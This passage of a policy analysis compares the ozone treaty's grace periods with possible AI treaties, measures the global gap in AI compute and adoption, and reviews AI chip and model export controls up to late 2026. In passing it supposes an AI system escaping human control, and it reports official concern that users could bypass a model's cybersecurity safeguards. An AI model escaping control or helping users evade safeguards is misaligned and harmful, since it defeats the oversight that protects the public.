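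The third element was money for the switch, which has become harder to get. In November 2026 the members met in Kigali to decide the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate and well below the nearly $1 billion budgeted for 2024 to 2026. The Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that the fund has difficulties besides a shortage of contributions. Even so, a developing country that misses a target could now make a better case under paragraph 6.

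Complaints have returned where money or substitutes are lacking. At talks in Bangkok in July 2026, recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Cuba argued that countries using very small amounts of HFCs face costs out of proportion to the funding they receive. In a discussion of the HFCs used as propellants in asthma inhalers, a delegate from a developing country wanted measures to stop patents on the new propellants from restricting the manufacture of generic inhalers. Patients cannot easily do without inhalers, so a common deadline would do little to help them if only a few foreign companies could make the replacement.

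### When a delay works against developing countries

Andersen and colleagues accept that the delay helped developing countries in the 1990s, but argue that for HFCs it now harms them. In 1987 rich countries made most of the products, employed most of the engineers and could pay for new technology. Today developing countries make about 90% of the world's cooling equipment, about 80% in China alone. Chinese factories already produce the replacement for HFCs, so there is less reason to wait for rich countries to develop one.

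Those factories have changed faster than the treaty requires. In 2015, 93% of the room air conditioners they made used older refrigerants. By 2024 the share was 21%, and the rest used newer refrigerants that do less damage to the climate. The newer machines also tend to use less electricity, which matters most in hot countries where people run them for much of the year.

Countries are free to act before the delay ends. Ghana stopped using R-22, an older refrigerant that damages ozone, in 2023, seven years before its deadline. It makes almost no cooling equipment, so it mainly had to change what it imported. But manufacturers can keep selling old machines wherever they remain legal, and buyers see the low price in the shop but not the later electricity bills. The delay therefore does the most harm where a government is too weak, or under too much pressure from importers, to set its own standards.

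The institute campaigns for faster cuts, so its estimates of savings call for some caution. But official figures also suggest that many countries didn't need all the time they had. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC production and use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, a year before the first freeze. This early fall may have a less flattering explanation. For most of these countries, the freeze level depended on their use from 2020 to 2022, so using more after 2022 no longer raised their limit.

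The argument also depends on a replacement that is cheaper to run, which inhalers do not yet have. For AI, the closest parallel is probably a delay in safety testing. If a country exempted AI products from tests for ten years, companies could sell systems there that they were not allowed to sell at home.

### Harm that adds up and harm from a single violator

Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals all countries release. A country with 1% of the world's emissions causes about 1% of the new damage while its delay lasts. Other countries can make up for it by cutting faster, and there is usually time to find and correct a violation, as happened with the illegal CFCs from China. But Jerry Mahlman, an American government scientist, estimated in the 1990s that cheating of only 10% could keep CFC levels from falling. The treaty therefore needed China and India to join, but could easily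 allow Ghana a delay.

Some harms from AI add up in a similar way, including fraud, fake videos and pollution from generating extra electricity. Giving a small country more time to deal with these would do little harm to the rest of the world.

A single catastrophe is different. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, or escaped human control, the size of the country it came from would not limit the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer of such a system had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a global disaster. If a treaty exempted twenty developers for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. A developer in Ghana would add as much to that risk as one in China, and nobody could repair the damage by making faster cuts later.

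This is a strong argument against an unlimited delay, but a weaker one against a delay with a ceiling. A country whose developers train only small models is far from building a system of this kind. Article 5 also had a ceiling, but it rose with population, which made sense for a harm that accumulates. An AI ceiling would have to apply to each model, because a large population doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Without a ceiling, companies from leading states could move their riskiest work to the exempt countries, as the joint ventures of the 1990s suggest.

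### A harmful input or the useful thing itself

The ozone treaty phased out chemicals used in refrigerators, but people could still have refrigerators. An AI limit may take away the useful product itself. If a hospital needs a capable model to read scans and a rule bars it from using one, more time to comply does not give the hospital another way to read them.

How serious this is depends on the rule. A ban on models that help to design pathogens would leave nearly all useful applications alone, and a specialised medical model might do the hospital's work without the dangerous abilities of a general one. A substitute for general capability is much harder to imagine, because the skills that make a model good at research may also make it dangerous. One might still emerge, since companies found substitutes for CFCs only after they expected to need them. But chemists then had a fairly clear task,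 which was to find other substances that could cool, spray or clean. Nobody can yet specify as precisely what a safe replacement for the most capable AI would be.

The final rule would be harder to equalise too, if leading states kept the models they had already trained.

Compensation would also be harder to calculate for AI. The Multilateral Fund can ask a refrigerator maker what new equipment costs and pay for it, but a country that gives up advanced AI loses an unknown amount of future income. A fund the size of the ozone fund would also be too small to build much AI. Rich countries paid in $5 billion over more than thirty years, which would buy about 160,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, fewer than one American company had in a single data centre that year.

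Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay to protect the ozone layer, because CFCs released anywhere would harm their own citizens. Andersen and colleagues argue that rich countries would have come out ahead even if they had paid the entire cost of replacing CFCs worldwide. If one dangerous AI system could harm everyone, leading states have a similar reason to pay latecomers to accept limits. The fear of a single violator is therefore a reason to give developing countries less time but more money.

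## Measurements: who can build and use advanced AI, and what keeps others out

A country can be behind in AI in three ways. It may lack the computers to build advanced models, its people may not use AI much, or the models they can get may be older than the best ones. These gaps are changing at different speeds, and restrictions are only one possible cause of each.

### The gap in building

In 2024, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 13.8 gigawatts, 67% of it in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) reached these figures by identifying which data centres were mainly for AI and adding up their capacity. Three countries had 81% of the total and ten had 93%. All other countries combined had just under one gigawatt, less than the state of Tennessee had.

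Electrical power is a rough guide to computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. This method also assigns each data centre to the country where it is located, whoever owns it, and can miss sites that companies don't disclose.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues instead counted chips, using a 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had roughly 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. The two methods agree well enough to make the American lead fairly certain, but China's true share could be quite different.

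In 2025, researchers at Oxford found that large cloud companies rent out AI chips from data centres in only about thirty countries. Their count leaves out machines that universities or companies keep for their own use, and a country with one small site counts the same as one with dozens.

Africa has more than 140 commercial data centres of all kinds, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), and 64 of them are in South Africa. Until recently, Amazon and Microsoft had no African cloud data centres outside South Africa, so African companies and researchers have usually rented computing power in Europe or the United States.

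Latecomers are falling further behind in their ability to build the newest AI models. CSIS's *An Open Door* cites an estimate that the cost of a leading model has grown two- to threefold each year for nine years. Older models are getting easier for latecomers to build, because the computing needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of leading firms' projected AI computing in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific.

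### The gap in use

Microsoft publishes the most detailed comparison of AI use between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during each period.

| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
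| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. Use has grown by about a quarter in both since early 2025, so people in the North are still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. If use in both keeps growing at the same rate, the gap in points will keep widening until use in the North starts to level off.

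Microsoft bases the estimates on data from its own products, which it adjusts for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The adjustment matters most where people go online mainly by phone, as in much of the Global South. Someone who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as someone who works with AI all day.

OpenAI found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, according to a list of studies compiled by Sachdev in *Sources*. This is compatible with Microsoft's figures, because growth from a low base adds few users. If use rises from 2% to 4% in one country and from 40% to 45% in another, it has doubled in the first, but the gap between them has grown from 38 to 41 percentage points.

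Anthropic's 2025 index covers conversations with its own model, Claude. A country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. The index provides little information about China or Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries may be smaller among small companies than across whole populations. In a survey for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), one in five small firms in six developing economies used AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share. Most of those firms used them for simple tasks such as searching for information, writing and translating.

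A UN panel was more worried. In July 2026, it warned that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026).

Countries that lead in building AI do not always lead in using it. The United States has most of the computing power but ranked 21st in use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33%. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led, at over 70% and 64%, although Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest models included none from either country.

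### The delay before others get comparable models

In 2025 Microsoft judged that only seven countries had models close to the best. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), China's best model was 5.3 months behind the leading American one, South Korea's 5.9, France's 7.0, Britain's 7.7, Canada's 7.8 and Israel's 11.6.

For everyone else, the delay before open-weight models match closed ones matters more, because any country can download open-weight models. Researchers estimate this delay by measuring how long open models take to match a closed model's test score. In 2025, CSIS cited a delay of about 15 months, based on older research. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months. In late 2026, the best open models, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind. The estimates used different methods, which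 may explain part of the drop, but the delay is probably much shorter than it was in 2024.

Test scores may overstate how capable open models are, since developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. The supply of open models depends on a few developers continuing to publish their weights, and they or their governments could end this.

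Running a large model is expensive even when its weights are free. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H100 chips hold only 640 gigabytes, so a typical installation uses sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With their servers, the sixteen chips draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, so running them all year would cost about $26,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

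A ministry could afford that. A village clinic could not, but it could use a model over the internet if it had a good connection, or run a much smaller one itself. CSIS reports an estimate that small language models use less than 20% of the energy of large ones, and the World Bank says developers can make small models that run offline on almost any hardware.

### Barriers other than restrictions

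Most developing countries are not the target of any AI control. For them, claim 3, that restrictions rather than poverty keep the gap open, is only one of several possible explanations.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much electricity, internet access and digital skills contribute to the gap in AI use. In the Global North, 98% of people have electricity, 90% use the internet and 70% have basic digital skills, compared with 89%, 66% and 48% in the Global South. If only people with these skills can use AI, about 39% of them do so in the North and about 32% in the South. The North's rate of AI use is 1.8 times the South's overall, but only about 1.2 times among people with the skills, so these basics might account for roughly two-thirds of the difference. The calculation is crude, partly because people with digital skills also tend to have higher incomes, but it leaves much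 less of the difference for restrictions to explain.

Conditions in some places are also worse than the averages suggest. In low-income countries, only 27% of people use the internet, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Even people with an electricity connection may not have power all day. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* describes blackouts as a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa. A data centre there needs its own generators, which makes computing more expensive.

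Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training models, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Foreign developers can reduce this barrier without any change in the rules. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. In Laos, use grew by 31% between early 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest rates in the world.

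Lack of money limits building advanced AI more than using it. Rebeca Grynspan, then head of the UN's trade and development agency, said in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on debt service than on health or education. Sirimanne and Tesfachew report in *How developing countries can make the most of AI* that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. They think such countries should use existing leading models.

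Grigorian, of the Center for Global Development, comes to a similar conclusion. He warns that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policies poorly, but argues that they can still encourage companies to adopt AI through better governance. Tax breaks, such as India's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies until 2047, are one of these poorly measured costs. The World Bank worries that countries competing for data centres in this way will undercut one another and strain their budgets further.

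The most detailed study of how organisations in the Global South adopt AI is New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), by Akash Kapur and Gillian Rosenberg. From interviews, surveys and case studies, they concluded that adoption depends on how well AI fits institutions and their ways of working, not on how capable the model is. If they are right, a restriction that keeps a hospital one model generation behind may matter less than whether its patient records are in order. But studies of AI in use can easily miss projects that never started because someone could not get the chips.

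Surveys of companies can also miss the effect of export controls. The World Bank found that firms say lack of knowledge and high costs are their main reasons for not adopting AI. Export controls could contribute to those costs, since a control that makes chips scarcer can raise the price of computing even for a company that has never heard of the control.

The American rule of January 2025 would have allowed each capped country about 50,000 H100s, worth about $1.6 billion at that year's prices. Very few poor countries could have bought or powered that many. The cap could have mattered to Saudi Arabia, India or Malaysia, which have money or attract foreign investment in large data centres. Claim 3 is therefore much more plausible for a small group of richer or larger latecomers than for the least developed countries.

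### Why a simple correlation proves little

Countries that face fewer US restrictions tend to have more AI computing power. But the United States restricts its close allies least, and most of them are rich, so this pattern would exist even if the restrictions had no effect.

The eighteen allies that the January 2025 rule exempted had far more AI data centres than most of the countries it capped. The rule cannot have caused this difference, because it never took effect.

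A country's ability to use advanced AI can also lead others to restrict it. The United States restricts China partly because China has the companies and power plants to use advanced chips on a huge scale. Those resources also give China more AI computing power than nearly every unrestricted country, so a careless comparison might suggest that controls increase computing power.

A better test would follow similar countries before and after a rule that covered only some of them. In October 2023, for instance, the United States extended its chip licensing to several dozen more countries, including Vietnam but not Indonesia. Researchers could match covered and uncovered countries by income, electricity supply and earlier data-centre growth, and check that chip purchases in both groups had been rising at the same rate before the rule.

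Suppose chip purchases rose from 100 to 150 in the restricted countries after the rule took effect, and from 100 to 250 in the others. Without the rule, the restricted countries would presumably have reached 250 too, so the rule reduced their purchases by 100, or 40% of what they would have bought.

A recession or some other problem could also have made chip purchases in the restricted countries fall behind. To check, researchers could look at purchases of ordinary servers, which do not need a licence. If those fell behind too, the chip rule was probably not the main cause. Researchers would also need records of refused and delayed licences, and a way to trace chips that arrived through other countries.

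Even a clear drop in purchases would not prove that a country had less AI to use, because its companies might rent computing power abroad instead. The drop also would not show that the divide was entrenched unless the shortfall lasted.

### Is it enough to use AI that others build?

Claim 2 is that what the rule denies latecomers matters for their development. Its strength depends on whether they lose access to AI altogether or only the ability to build the most advanced models.

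The World Bank gives several examples of countries benefiting from AI without having to train a leading model. In Bangladesh, AI that analyses medical images let clinics screen 40% more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes. AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message gave pupils nearly a full year's extra learning for as little as $5 each.

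These are successes that the World Bank chose to report, and good evidence is scarce. By the Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Imported systems can also be poorly suited to local conditions. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions justified. The remedy is to adapt a model using local data, which is much cheaper than training a leading one.

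For whole economies there are only estimates. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries significantly more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. Both shares are lower in developing countries mainly because more people there work on farms and in other manual jobs. These forecasts could be wrong if AI and robots become good at manual work.

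The most serious objection is that AI may destroy the industries through which poor countries expected to grow. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Countries such as South Korea grew by selling what their cheap labour produced, and learned more advanced skills by doing so.
2. Many poor countries now hope to do the same with services such as call centres and data entry. Kenya, for example, wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years.
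3. AI may soon do this work for less than even a poorly paid worker.
4. The income would then go to the companies that own the AI, mostly in rich countries.
5. Governments of those countries could tax that income to support workers who lose their jobs, but Kenya's could not.

A World Bank report adds that no established global institution could redistribute income between countries on the necessary scale.

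The danger varies a lot between countries. The Philippines earned about $38 billion from outsourced services in 2024, around 8% of its national income. If AI replaced half of that work, the direct loss would be about 4% of national income, and gains in clinics and schools might take years to make up for it. A country that depends mainly on farming would lose much less.

The evidence for step 3 is still mostly forecasts, such as one that India could lose half a million outsourcing jobs in three years. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* calls the collapse of poor countries' old route to growth "possibly irreversible", a much stronger claim than the figures support. The World Bank finds that AI-related exports and start-ups are growing in low- and middle-income countries. It also finds that countries that use AI a lot tend to export more goods and services for AI. This is only a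 correlation, but it suggests that countries can earn money from AI without owning a leading model.

Even if the forecasts are right, building a national model would not bring Kenya's call centres back, because American banks that replace them with AI would do so whether or not Kenya had its own model. Kenya would recover the lost income only if its model won foreign customers from much larger companies. A rule that stopped Kenya from training large models would therefore cause little of this loss, though a rule that slowed AI everywhere might delay it.

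The argument about bargaining power is stronger, since dependence on a foreign model does give its supplier leverage. The World Bank advises buying from several countries and designing systems so that officials can replace one model with another. Its examples are India's and Brazil's instant-payment networks, which many competing companies can connect to. Having several suppliers helps only if they answer to different governments, and most of the best models now come from the United States or China.

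Open-weight models are hard to withdraw, so they give a country some further protection if it has enough chips to run them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A rule that cut off chips for running models, or stopped developers from publishing weights, would therefore harm most latecomers more than a ban on training the largest models would.

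## Case records: AI restrictions since 2022

Governments first restricted sales of AI chips. They have since restricted access to finished models and rented computing power, as well as exports of AI technology. Most of these rules are American, because American companies design the best chips and train most of the leading models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls.

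### Chips for China, October 2022

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for selling China the fastest AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips, and planned to refuse most applications. The rule also applied to foreign companies that made such chips with American technology. BIS said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and abuse human rights.

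The controls are still in force, though BIS has changed them several times. At first they covered only chips that were both very fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 and, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also extended the controls on chip-making machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes. Manufacturers then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that they had legally shipped over a million of these by early 2025.

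Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

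### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

A company that cannot import chips may be able to rent them in another country. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, made this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*: AI chips, unlike missiles, are useful to someone far away, so a barred company can use a data centre in Malaysia. The outgoing Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three tiers:

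- Eighteen close allies, including Japan and Britain, could buy chips with few limits.
- Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal.
- All other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy chips up to a national cap.

BIS measured the cap in *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Each country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million units from 2025 to 2027. One H100 counts as 15,832 units, so the cap was about 49,900 H100s.

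Most discussion of the rule concentrated on this number, but a middle-tier country could get chips in several ways:

| Route | Who could use it | Approximate limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Individual buyers | 1,700 per buyer each year, outside the cap |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer | 50,000 for the whole country |
| Agreement with Washington | Governments that aligned their export controls with American ones | 100,000 for the whole country |
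| National operator approval | Companies from any country outside the embargoed tier | 320,000 per company in each country |
| Universal operator approval | Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips imported under either kind of operator approval did not count against the national cap. One approved company could therefore have imported about six times a country's ordinary allocation. To get approval, a company had to meet demanding standards for data security, supply chains and staff. A large Indian conglomerate could probably have met them, while a small African company might have had to rely on the allowance for small orders.

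Universal approval was mainly useful to American cloud companies. It could have put many advanced chips in a latecomer state, but an American company would have owned them and decided who could use them.

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. It also cited a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology, so keeping the American lead was one of the rule's stated aims. But BIS also said that trusted users abroad should have advanced AI, because it could improve health care, education and food supplies.

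The cap makes more sense as a way to keep very large data centres in allied countries and out of China's reach than as a way to stop people using AI to make weapons. Sixteen H100s can run a large model, so a limit of 50,000 would not have stopped anyone from asking such a model how to make a pathogen.

It is also unclear what the final rule would have been. BIS set no caps for the years after 2027 because it expected both AI and security needs to change. A latecomer could not tell whether its limit would rise, stay the same or disappear.

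The cap was never really tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The withdrawal caused some confusion about older rules. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that these sales had needed a licence since 2023, wherever the subsidiary was.

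Richer countries in the middle tier made their own deals with Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised one Emirati and one Saudi company to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each company could get the equivalent of about 87,500 H100s, more than the old cap for a whole country.

### Would the cap have held anyone back?

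Most developing countries were far below the cap. In 2024, the countries outside the top ten together had just under one gigawatt of AI data centres. Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 20 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power about 800,000 of these chips. That is about 4,400 for each of the roughly 180 countries, less than a tenth of the cap. The typical poor country had even fewer, because a handful of richer ones raise the average.

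Known plans for Africa would also have stayed well below the caps. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 across several countries over the following years. All these chips together would have used less than a third of one country's cap.

India was closer to the limit. In May 2025 its government said a national programme offered researchers and companies about 34,000 AI chips of various kinds. Private data centres had more.

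The cap would probably have limited Malaysia's chip imports. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, in the first four months of 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, that money would buy around 200,000 of them, four times the three-year cap.

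Not all of these chips stayed in Malaysia. Some probably left legally inside finished servers, and Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports signs of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Subtracting $3 billion from the four-month total still leaves enough to buy about 110,000 H100s. Importers may also have been stockpiling before the May deadline, so the figure could overstate normal demand.

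Construction plans suggest that demand would have stayed high. SemiAnalysis counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under development in Malaysia, enough for some 2.4 million H100s. American cloud companies could have installed many of those chips without counting them against the cap. The cap would mainly have limited Malaysian companies without operator approval and the Chinese customers who wanted to rent from them.

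Even a country at the cap could have trained a very large model. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for their draft treaty, 50,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in just over three weeks. At first, the cap would therefore have limited the size of a country's AI industry more than its ability to train one leading model. A fixed number of chips would have become more of an obstacle as leading models grew.

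### The order against foreign users, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country.

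To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older models stayed available. Anthropic restored the two models on 1 July, after nineteen days.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, officials were apparently worried that users could bypass safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks such as finding software weaknesses. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written evidence. It also argued, in a statement that LBC quoted, that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

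Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger. But nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones, because an American criminal could exploit the same flaw. The best defence of the distinction is that American police can reach a suspect in Ohio more easily than one abroad.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model, since a user who types a question never receives the weights. The order also applied equally to allies and other countries. A British company lost access along with a Kenyan one, although the January 2025 rule had placed Britain in its most favoured tier.

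This case is weaker evidence of how much harm a withdrawal can do. DW reported that Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, three days before the order, and had mostly limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Few customers could have rebuilt their work around either model in that time.

### China's draft export controls, October 2026

China is the main target of American chip controls, but it also restricts exports of its own technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, software agents and large groups of chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

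The draft would require Chinese exporters to get a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the list is final, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

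A supplier can cut off a latecomer's access to an online model, but not to one the latecomer has installed. The draft restricts installation, the more independent option, and leaves online use alone. The American rule of January 2025 had a similar tendency, since it let American companies place far more chips in a country than local buyers could get through ordinary licences.

Much of this depends on how China treats open-weight models. The exemption covers already published models, and a simple licence might make little difference to new ones. If officials delayed or refused those licences, latecomers would lose one of their main alternatives to renting.

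### Chips that Chinese companies rent, November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The security argument for controlling chip sales also applies to chip rentals, because a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as useful to China's armed forces as one trained in Beijing.

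ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026. Its forecast, made before the rule took effect, was 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The rule also affects countries that host these data centres. A Malaysian operator with Chinese customers may have to replace them or apply for an American licence. Local companies could benefit, but only if the operator then offers its spare chips at a lower price and they can use that much computing power.

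After less than three weeks, there are only predictions about the effect on China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses these chips entirely.

### What four years of controls have done to China

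The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from making very capable models, including most of the best open-weight ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the American lead was three to six months and has recently grown to about nine.

Chinese companies have used a great many American chips, so these results don't show that China can manage without them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Chinese companies also bought weaker American chips legally, rented stronger ones abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American models.

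Scarcity may have encouraged Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links recent changes in training techniques and the boom in open models to the shift towards Chinese hardware. The effect of scarcity is difficult to separate from that of ordinary competition, since every developer saves money by using fewer chips.

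China has also made more chips of its own. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by March 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run models. DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them, which suggests that Huawei's chips are easier to adopt for inference than for training.

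Computing power is still scarce. Cottier and Bye studied Horinger, a Huawei site that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They measured its cooling equipment in satellite images and used this to work out how much electricity the buildings could use. From that, they estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's better chips and 8,000 older ones would fill the site. Each of the better chips does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of roughly 81,000 H100s in total.

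That is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The true number could be from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12%. Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, based on the power estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while a real H100 and its share of the server need about 1.25. China's plentiful electricity therefore partly makes up for its weaker chips.

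A wider comparison gives a similar picture to that of a single site, which could mislead because China might spread its chips over more places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure leaves out other Chinese chip makers, so it somewhat exaggerates the national gap.

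The controls are a major cause of the shortage. AI chips need fast memory, most of which comes from South Korean and American companies, and the United States restricts its sale to China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two estimates gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output of computing power.

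The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an article arguing for keeping the controls. According to the article, three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice, so American controls do not account for the whole gap. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would have roughly seven times the capacity of Horinger. China may be giving up computing power now so that its companies keep buying Huawei's chips, which may be sensible for a government that expects Washington to change the rules again.

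Even so, claim 3, that the rule keeps the gap open, is much stronger for China than for most latecomers. China has the money, electricity and engineers to use far more chips than it can get. The evidence for a lasting gap in models is weaker, because Chinese companies have had far less computing power than their American rivals for years and their models have still stayed within months of the American ones.

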